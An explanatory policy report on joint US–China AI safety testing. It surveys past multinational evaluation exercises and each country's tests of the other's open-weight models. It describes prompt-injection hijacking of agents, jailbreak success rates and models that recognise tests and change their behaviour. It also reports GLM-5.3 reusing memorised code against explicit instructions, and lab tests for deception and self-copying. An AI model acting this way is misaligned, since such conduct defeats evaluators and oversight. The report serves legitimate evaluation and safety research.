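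### The candidates compared

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate individual AI systems, so the table below applies their four risks to some likely candidates. Each rating is for a particular test, since the same system could be harmless in one test and sensitive in another. The ratings are rough judgements, and others could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

| System and test | Makes AI more capable generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm | Suitable for a first joint test? |
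|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight chat model: wrong answers to everyday medical questions | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Medical imaging: missed tumours in published scans | Low | Low | Low, but high with hospital records | Low | Yes, with published scans |
| Driving software: emergency braking in a simulator | Low | Medium | Medium, because of maps and camera footage | Medium | Only on invented roads |
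| Ship collision avoidance: crossing traffic in a simulator | Low | Medium, because of uncrewed warships | Low with invented harbours | Low | Yes, if the scenarios are civilian |
| Weather forecasting: past storms, using published models | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, though it teaches little about AI safety |
| Customer-service agent: mistakes in an imaginary shop | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Medium, because the agent can act | Yes, on isolated machines |
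| Closed frontier model: any test | Low | High | High | High | No |
| Any model: cyber or biological capability | Medium | High | High | Medium | No, though officials could discuss general methods |

Weather forecasting is the safest choice. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are both available to download and were trained on the same public European archive of past weather. Testers could compare each model's forecast of a typhoon with the path it actually took, which would avoid disputes over the correct answers. However, meteorologists already compare forecasts across borders, and neither government would learn from the exercise how the other decides that a chatbot is safe.

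Open-weight chat models are more useful to test because they use the same kind of technology as the systems that worry both governments. Each side also has something to contribute, since testing a model in many languages requires cultural knowledge that one country alone is unlikely to have. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged its models might not account for biases that matter outside China.

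Customer-service agents may be the most informative of the suitable candidates. Testers could set up an imaginary shop with invented customers and check whether the agent refunds somebody who isn't entitled to a refund, or reveals another customer's address. Whether an agent stays within its permissions is much the same problem that Triolo expects the new incident channel to deal with, and the imaginary shop lets both sides study it without sharing any secrets. The testers would have to cut the agent off from the internet, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

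A closed frontier model is the least suitable system for joint testing, though some methods reduce some of the risk by letting a rival test the model without obtaining it.

### Dual use and other hard cases

It is more practical to choose systems by how much the rival's armed forces would gain from a test, beyond what they could get from published work, than to exclude everything dual-use. Almost every useful technology has some military use, so excluding them all would leave almost nothing to test. Software that keeps a ferry from hitting a fishing boat could also guide an uncrewed warship through a busy strait, and armed forces also want better weather forecasts. The rival's forces would gain very little from a test of whether the ferry software follows the ordinary rules of navigation in an invented harbour, but they might gain a good deal from seeing how it copes when testers jam its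 satellite navigation. Almost any test of systems that advise commanders in war would give away too much, so those systems need a different approach.

Automated-driving systems are less suitable for joint testing than they seem, because both governments already treat cars as a security matter. Chinese rules issued in 2021 restrict the export of data about traffic around military sites, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department barred Chinese automated-driving software from new passenger cars, starting with the 2027 model year. Testing in a fictional city would avoid the need to share real maps, but it would do little to reduce political objections.

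Tests for false content require no military or commercial secrets, so they count as non-sensitive, but the two governments disagree about what is false. A question about the status of Taiwan would end the exercise. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the AI dialogue before the September summit, expects that the two sides will never agree on censorship. Questions about drug doses, arithmetic and traffic law would work better because the same answers are wrong in both countries.

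Some subjects will also become sensitive later. Bucknall and colleagues mention nuclear research, which scientists discussed fairly openly before governments made it secret, and warn that safeguards that seem sufficient now may not be later. Shared methods are a greater concern than shared models, since a published model is already available to everyone. "Think step by step" must have looked like a minor prompting tip before developers started building it into their products. The two governments could review the subject before each new round of testing and stop when it became too valuable, but each side's testers would still know what they had already learned.

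### What the law allows

American export rules cover software and technology as well as goods. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen counts as an export even if the conversation takes place in Washington. The rules generally do not apply to unclassified software and technology published for anyone to obtain. The weights of an open-weight model therefore present little difficulty, but an unpublished tool for testing the model might pose a problem.

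Closed models are more complicated. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally abolished the control category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal did not free companies to share their closed models with Chinese testers. The department evidently has other powers, since it used export regulations to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's Fable 5.

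The November rule that removed the category also restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries. Officials had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. An alert from another firm, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Testing a chatbot takes far less than that, but the threshold appears to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. A joint team that rented machines in Singapore might therefore have to find out who else was using the data centre,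 so it would be simpler for each team to use computers in its own country.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It came out five days after Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created a separate exemption for technical standards so that American companies could work on them with Chinese organisations. It covers some lightly controlled software and technology that a company releases while developing a standard for publication. Two institutes that wanted to write a common method for testing chatbots would therefore face less legal risk inside a standards body than in a private arrangement.

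Chinese law focuses more on data and who holds it. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, "important data" must pass a security assessment before it leaves the country. Since regulators relaxed this rule in March 2024, organisations need not treat data as important unless officials have told them it is or published a notice saying so. Data from academic cooperation can also leave without an assessment if it contains nothing personal or important. Test questions written for the joint tests should qualify for this exemption, though hospital scans probably would not.

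China's state secrets law is harder to plan around. It can cover science and technology as well as defence, and a 2024 revision extended it to "work secrets", meaning internal government information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. An unpublished scoring key from a Chinese regulator might well count as a work secret, so a Chinese official would be wise to get written permission before discussing anything beyond the published standards. China also requires licences to export certain AI technologies, though its companies routinely publish their models' weights.

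Lawyers in both countries will find it easiest to approve a test that uses a published model and newly written questions, with results that both sides intend to publish. Even such a test needs approval, and the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society describes makes that harder to get here too. An engineer could explain why a set of questions is harmless, but the final decision may rest with a security official who has never run an evaluation and will have little reason to approve them.

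### Whether a harmless test is worth running

If the governments exclude everything sensitive, what remains may be too trivial to build trust. Several supporters of US–China cooperation would rather start with the dangerous subjects. Castro wrote in China Daily that cooperation mattered for "strategic safety issues, not commercial or consumer concerns". An analysis published by CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups "logical starting points".

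*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), by two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, also suggests leaving commercial AI out of the official talks and concentrating on military AI, because the Trump administration does not want to burden American companies with regulation. That is a good reason to avoid negotiating rules for companies, but a weaker reason to avoid testing a product, since a test does not oblige anyone to change anything.

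Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for the official dialogue on their value and the chance of real progress. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six had taken part in unofficial talks on AI safety. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the risks from non-state actors all ranked near the top when he combined the two ratings, but ordinary product safety did not.

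The poll is small, and Kimmel drew the participants from his own contacts and their referrals. The former officials were also much more pessimistic than the overall ranking suggests. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The experts were also rating subjects for discussion, and a subject that is among the best for discussion can be among the worst for joint testing. For example, two governments can discuss how to keep terrorists from using a model to make a pathogen without showing each other their test questions, but they could hardly run the test together without sharing them.

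A common reply to the objection is that small steps lead to larger ones. In Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), analysts said an early success might let the dialogue expand into joint safety exercises, and Sheehan proposed a pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control as a symbolic first step. Biden and Xi made nearly that pledge in Lima nine months later, but no joint exercise followed. The change of administration in Washington is part of the reason, though the episode is still evidence that symbolic success does not lead to practical work by itself.

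A subject can be important without being secret. Locks on nuclear weapons, for example, are meant to prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States could share the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

Some work on AI testing has the same combination. If a model was trained on the test questions, its score will be too high, and both countries need ways to detect this whatever they are testing for. They could also test the software that monitors an AI system. Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluating such monitors does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating models directly. In the imaginary shop, the two teams could instruct an open-weight agent to steal from the till and see how often each team's monitor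 detected the theft. They would have to agree on what counts as theft and how many false alarms a shopkeeper would tolerate, and neither could be sure beforehand whose monitor would do better.

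## Joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes

Governments have tested AI systems together at least three times, always without China, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The American member, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

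In December 2025 the network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out. It suits the joint tests quite well, because in all three the institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods and treated the models' scores as secondary.

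### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams' experts met weekly, recorded their choices, and used both Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot.

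The teams chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer, which test whether the model makes something up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the American team ran it. The teams knew the first two were probably too easy to show anything new about the model, but they wanted to find out what happens when several institutes give one model the same questions.

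On the maths problems, Singapore measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The British and American margins of error were only about half a point, so the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States is unlikely to be due to chance. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States even used the same eight examples.

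To find the cause, the teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and a model that reaches its limit may never give an answer. Their programs also extracted the final answer in different ways, so one could miss a correct answer that another would find. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

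| Team | Maths problems correct | Reading score (F1) | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The reading test produced a wider gap, although none of the three scores came from a bug or other mistake. The F1 score compares the words in the model's answer with those in the correct one. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that are correct and R is the share of the correct words that the model included. If the correct answer is "copper wire" and the model replies "They used copper wire", P is 0.5, R is 1 and the score is 0.67, although the reply is right. The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions,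 and a model given precise instructions on the form of its answer probably loses fewer marks in this way. The teams found that a range of scores from different ways of prompting described the model better than any single figure.

In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given it worked examples in English even for questions in other languages, which may have widened the gap. After discussing these results, the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

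### Ten languages and a machine judge

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in which native speakers played a large part. The first results appeared in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of the exercise in full. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

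The institutes took 699 English prompts from public collections, covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. One prompt asked how to work out somebody's home address from their internet address. The institutes used people and machines to produce more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. Singapore then tested the models in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to see whether a different set-up changed the results.

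A third language model judged each answer, then speakers of each language did the same, and the institutes used the human judgment when the two differed. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, though the institutes did not reveal which was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

The machine judge disagreed with the human scorers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In Japan's figures for one set of 400 answers from one model, the human scorers found 81 unacceptable. The judge caught only 41 of these, though it never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. Often the model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The human scorers could see the judge's verdicts in this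 round, so the disagreement might have been greater if they had scored blind.

The human scorers were not entirely consistent either. Korean reviewers frequently disagreed, and one changed their mind after seeing the same answer again. In some Mandarin tests, the model repeated a password, apparently by accident, and the Chinese-language scorer counted this as a successful attack while the English-language scorer did not.

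Translation sometimes changed the test. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts useless as tests of misuse. American and Chinese scorers would have the same trouble with any question that depends on local law.

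The exercise also had a cyber part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain tested Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks called Cybench and on an internal benchmark that France had developed. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and the United States helped with the analysis. This time the teams agreed beforehand on how to prompt the model, which made the review faster than in the pilot.

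### Agents with imaginary tools

The third exercise tested agents. The network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers one set of tests led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of private information, and another led by Britain on cyber abilities.

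For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The institutes wrote simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money, so that the agents' actions would have no real effects. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest contained traps, such as a password among messages the user wanted the agent to post.

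The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

Two models acted as judges, and the institutes now kept their verdicts separate from the human scorers' main sheets. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human scorers on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were stricter than the human scorers in Mandarin, though the judges were usually more lenient. A US–China test that relied on a machine judge could therefore make a model look safer in one language than in the other even if it behaved the same in both.

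In the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 from a second public set, Intercode. They allowed ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With ordinary prompts, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode but only about 11% on Cybench. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and barely affected the other's. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect, because they usually found a workaround.

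The members do not seem to have run a fourth joint test in 2026, and have worked on common guidance instead. In February they published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in the United States (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). Their first full guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), came out in July and explains to independent evaluators how to choose a benchmark, elicit a model's abilities and keep proper logs.

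### The procedure, step by step

The details varied, but the three exercises followed roughly the same routine:

1. **Choose a model.** The institutes mostly used open-weight models. A closed model appeared only in the third exercise.
2. **Choose the questions.** They adapted public benchmarks, for example by turning "how can I do this" into "do this for me" when testing agents. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks of its own.
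3. **Translate them.** A machine often produced the first draft and a native speaker corrected it. With agents, the institutes also had to translate parts of the tools, and if a name changed in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail through no fault of its own.
4. **Fix the prompts and settings.** These include the exact version of the model, the temperature, the worked examples, the limit on output and the number of attempts.
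5. **Run the model.** Either one institute runs it for everybody, as Singapore did for most of the language tests, or each runs it on its own machines.
6. **Score the answers.** A model gives a first verdict. People then score the answers from a written guide, with a separate label for any that they cannot judge.
7. **Reconcile the differences.** The teams compare logs, discuss borderline cases, correct their code and, if necessary, run the test again.
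8. **Publish.** The reports describe the methods in detail. The institutes put the prompts from the second exercise online, but hid the models' identities behind letters when giving their scores.

When Singapore ran the models for everyone, the other participants scored outputs they mostly had not seen being generated. This is a sensible way for friendly governments to save work. American and Chinese teams would each want to run the model themselves, so a test between them would be more like the small 2024 pilot than the larger exercises that followed.

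### Honest differences that look like bad faith

Suppose the two teams furthest apart in the pilot had been American and Chinese, and the American team had scored an American model at 96.4% and the Chinese team at 89.9%. The difference came from a limit on text length and the code that read the answers. But an official in Washington could easily conclude that the Chinese team had marked the model down on purpose, and an official in Beijing might suspect that the Americans had tuned the test to raise its score.

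In the pilot, the teams explained the gap by reading the transcripts together. Exchanging only error rates and a few sample answers, which seemed prudent for rivals testing sensitive systems, would probably have left it unexplained. This is another reason for two rivals to start with something harmless. If neither the questions nor the answers are worth hiding, each team can hand over its complete logs when the other doubts its result.

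The reading test would cause a dispute that is harder to resolve, because sharing code would not have made the British and American scores agree. Each team had made a reasonable choice about how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. In a test for a dangerous ability, the team that put in less effort would report a lower score, and its rival might think it was hiding something. The two sides could avoid much of this by writing down their plan beforehand, including how much effort each will put into prompting, as members of the network also discussed after the pilot. If they disagree on how much effort is right, they can run the test both ways and publish both scores.

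The pilot teams noted that results can depend on the hardware and on quantization, which is storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. A Chinese team short of advanced chips might have to use a quantized copy of a very large model. It should disclose this before the test, because otherwise its lower score may look like sabotage.

The test can also be faulty. In one Intercode task, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this error for four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A team in Beijing, working behind China's internet filters, might have download failures more often than a team in Maryland. The simplest remedy is to put every file on the test machine beforehand and disconnect it from the internet.

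Chance also affects the results. On 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, the stronger model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The weaker model did so on 45. Two teams that tried each task once could therefore get different results on many of them, even with identical settings. Repeating the tasks reduces this problem, and most of the benefit came from the first five attempts.

With an open-weight model, either side can copy the other's settings and rerun the test, so a false result is fairly easy to expose. But a team that doubts a result still has to ask for the logs before accusing the other side, and the pilot's weekly meetings made that easy. American and Chinese teams would need a similar arrangement from the start, and it would help if they checked early scores for errors before sharing them with their political superiors.

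### Models that recognise a test

According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, some models can also now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model could therefore behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

In the third exercise, recognising the test seems to have had the opposite effect. One task told the agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent did so, describing the task as an exercise and advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer, so testers cannot assume that its true behaviour is more dangerous than what they saw.

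In the English tests, the institutes noticed at least two cases of this kind with one agent and five with the other. They did not count cases in the other languages. That is a small share of 156 tasks, but an agent can recognise a simulation without mentioning it, so the real number may be higher.

Much of the problem came from unrealistic simulations. A simulated version of GitHub, the website where programmers share code, did not support the search commands that the real one accepts. One jailbreak prompt in the second exercise described a bank customer called John Doe with the telephone number 123-456-7890, which most people would recognise as made up. Models may also have seen public test questions in training. Max Fenkell of the American company Scale AI told FedScoop that, for this reason, his company had kept private the questions in a chemistry benchmark it built with CAISI.

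This gives American and Chinese testers one more innocent reason to disagree. Suppose each team built its own version of the imaginary shop and an agent behaved better in the American one. The Chinese team might accuse the developer of training the agent to recognise American tests, when the real reason was that the American shop's customers were less convincing. Using the same shop at both sites would rule out that explanation. The teams could then run some tasks twice, once with obviously invented details and once with realistic ones, to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They should also keep the agent's written reasoning, as Seah and colleagues recommend, and count how often it mentions a simulation. None of this would catch a model that suspects a test but shows no sign of it, but it would give both teams the same evidence.

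### What two rivals could copy

The institutes revealed little because they mostly tested public models on everyday harms, using published questions and software that anybody can download. American and Chinese teams could do the same. They could also follow the institutes in reporting scores under letters instead of model names, which spares a company embarrassment and gives its government less reason to object. With only two models, though, readers might guess which was which. Choosing the models would also be more delicate between rivals than it was for the institutes, whose named models came from companies in member countries. One American and one Chinese model would be the fairest pair.

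The cyber work would be much harder to copy. France let Britain run an internal French benchmark, which meant trusting another country with questions that are useful only while they stay private. Even close partners limit such sharing, and rivals would presumably share less. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the rest of the network, withhold others and decide the remainder case by case. UK AISI, summarizing the Canadian institute's advice, says that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but may withhold data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks.

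American involvement has also been uneven. The United States helped lead the pilot and contributed to the cyber part of the second exercise, but the full reports on the second and third exercises do not list it as a participant. The third exercise still used software for running Cybench that CAISI had made public, and China could use the same software without any agreement.

The exercises provide some evidence that joint testing builds working relationships. Of the 46 people named as contributors in the full report on the second exercise, 33 contributed again to the third, which was harder. But nobody measured whether they trusted each other more at the end. They also worked for governments that were already friendly. They had little reason to falsify a score or suspect a colleague of doing so, so the routine for settling disagreements has never been tested by an accusation of cheating.

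The pilot is the best exercise for the two countries to copy, although it looks the least impressive. Everybody expected a large model to do well at school maths, but the teams learned that their methods gave different results and found out why in less than two months. An American and a Chinese team could repeat it with school maths in English and Chinese. If their first scores differed by six points, they would have a real disagreement to settle at very little risk.

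## How each country tests the other's open-weight models

American and Chinese testers already examine each other's AI models without asking permission or sharing results. Open weights make this easy for the Americans. CAISI can download a Chinese model from Hugging Face and run it on servers it controls, so the developer never sees the test questions. Chinese testers can do the same only with the few capable American models whose weights are public, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

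This is the loosest form of parallel testing. Each country chooses its own method and learns the other's results from its report.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish what it found. The first report, published that September, covered DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn international attention to Chinese AI earlier that year. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

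DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task, a failure known as agent hijacking.

CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were modest. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's models, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

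CAISI has since reported on models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM.

| Model | Report | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | 94% of malicious requests answered after a jailbreak; American models 8% | Four times the American rate |
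| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks for agents | No results | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | No public hijacking attack worked; no refusals in 10 tasks on building cyber exploits | No results |
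| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber only: well behind the American leaders | Safeguards did not prevent attempted cyberattacks | No results |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber only: about four months behind | See Anthropic's tests below | No results |

The political results stop after Kimi K2 Thinking. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that follows competition with China, asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda again, since the Action Plan had explicitly required it. He also complained about CAISI's leadership, after Chris Fall resigned as director in July, three months into the job. A joint test would be easier to arrange without the political questions, whatever the reason for dropping them.

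The Kimi result does offer one lesson about method. CAISI found the model heavily censored in Chinese but hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic, so a team that tested it only in English would have missed most of the effect. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in its first DeepSeek report. It also put the new questions to DeepSeek R1-0528, and found that model about as censored in Chinese as Kimi.)

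### What "eight months behind" means

To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged, CAISI (2026) borrowed a technique from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5's odds would be 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance. CAISI then looked for the American model that had performed at about DeepSeek's level, and found GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

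DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three sets of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to every American model's score. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so no developer could have trained a model on them. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight could therefore both be honest, but DeepSeek cannot check CAISI's because it has never seen the tasks.

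### The limits of the method

The safeguard comparisons did not test American and Chinese models under the same conditions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the American models ran with all the filters their developers add for the public, while the Chinese models ran without any extra filters, as they would for somebody who downloaded them. That is a fair comparison for an American company deciding whether to install GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It is much less useful for judging how carefully Z.ai runs its own service, which CAISI did not test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less, so CAISI treats its figures as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model.

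Small choices in the set-up also affect capability scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of the company's published scores. Even so, CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 on a benchmark called ExploitBench differed slightly, from 21.4% in this report to 24% in its Kimi K3 report later that month, although it had every reason to want them to agree.

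A model may also remember the answers. Irregular, an AI security company, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In other tests, the model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even though Irregular had expressly forbidden it. A tester who checks only the final answer would record these runs as successes.

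Chinese models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months they went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models. The earliest CAISI results may therefore be more reliable in this respect than the latest, even though the methods have improved.

### British and Japanese checks

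UK AISI has provided the best outside check on CAISI's cyber findings. In July 2026, it estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. It rated GLM-5.2 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, and with Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long simulated attacks. CAISI had also picked Opus 4.6 as the closest match. UK AISI's earlier internal tests, on open-weight models from January to September 2025, had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

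This is useful support for CAISI, though the two institutes are close partners and use some of the same software. They also tested Kimi K3 together that month, before Moonshot had published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark.

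Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 in October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. Three governments have now found strong cyber abilities in Z.ai's models, which makes it hard to dismiss the concern as an American invention. But all three are allies, so a Chinese official might reasonably ask for a test by a country outside that group.

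### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have looked for many of the same dangers. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested American and Chinese models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, manipulating people, deceiving operators and copying themselves without permission. It set two thresholds for each risk. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards and restricted use, while crossing a "red line" means the developer should suspend work on the model or withdraw it.

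No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most belonged there for biology and chemistry too. A few reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or self-copying. In its main conclusions, the laboratory sorted the models by level of danger and did not say that one country was ahead, whereas nearly every CAISI report opens with how far China is behind. In early 2026 the laboratory published a second edition with harder cyber scenarios and new tests of agents.

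The cyber finding is out of date. The laboratory ran its tests in 2025, before Claude Mythos or GLM-5.3 existed, and a model that can attack a company network without help would presumably get a different grade today.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks risks in models from China, the United States and Europe. For cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, it scores each model's capability and how safely it behaves, then combines the two scores in a risk index. A strong model with good safeguards can therefore rank as less risky than a weaker one with hardly any. This design would also be sensible for a joint test, because each government could learn something about its own models without first settling which country is ahead.

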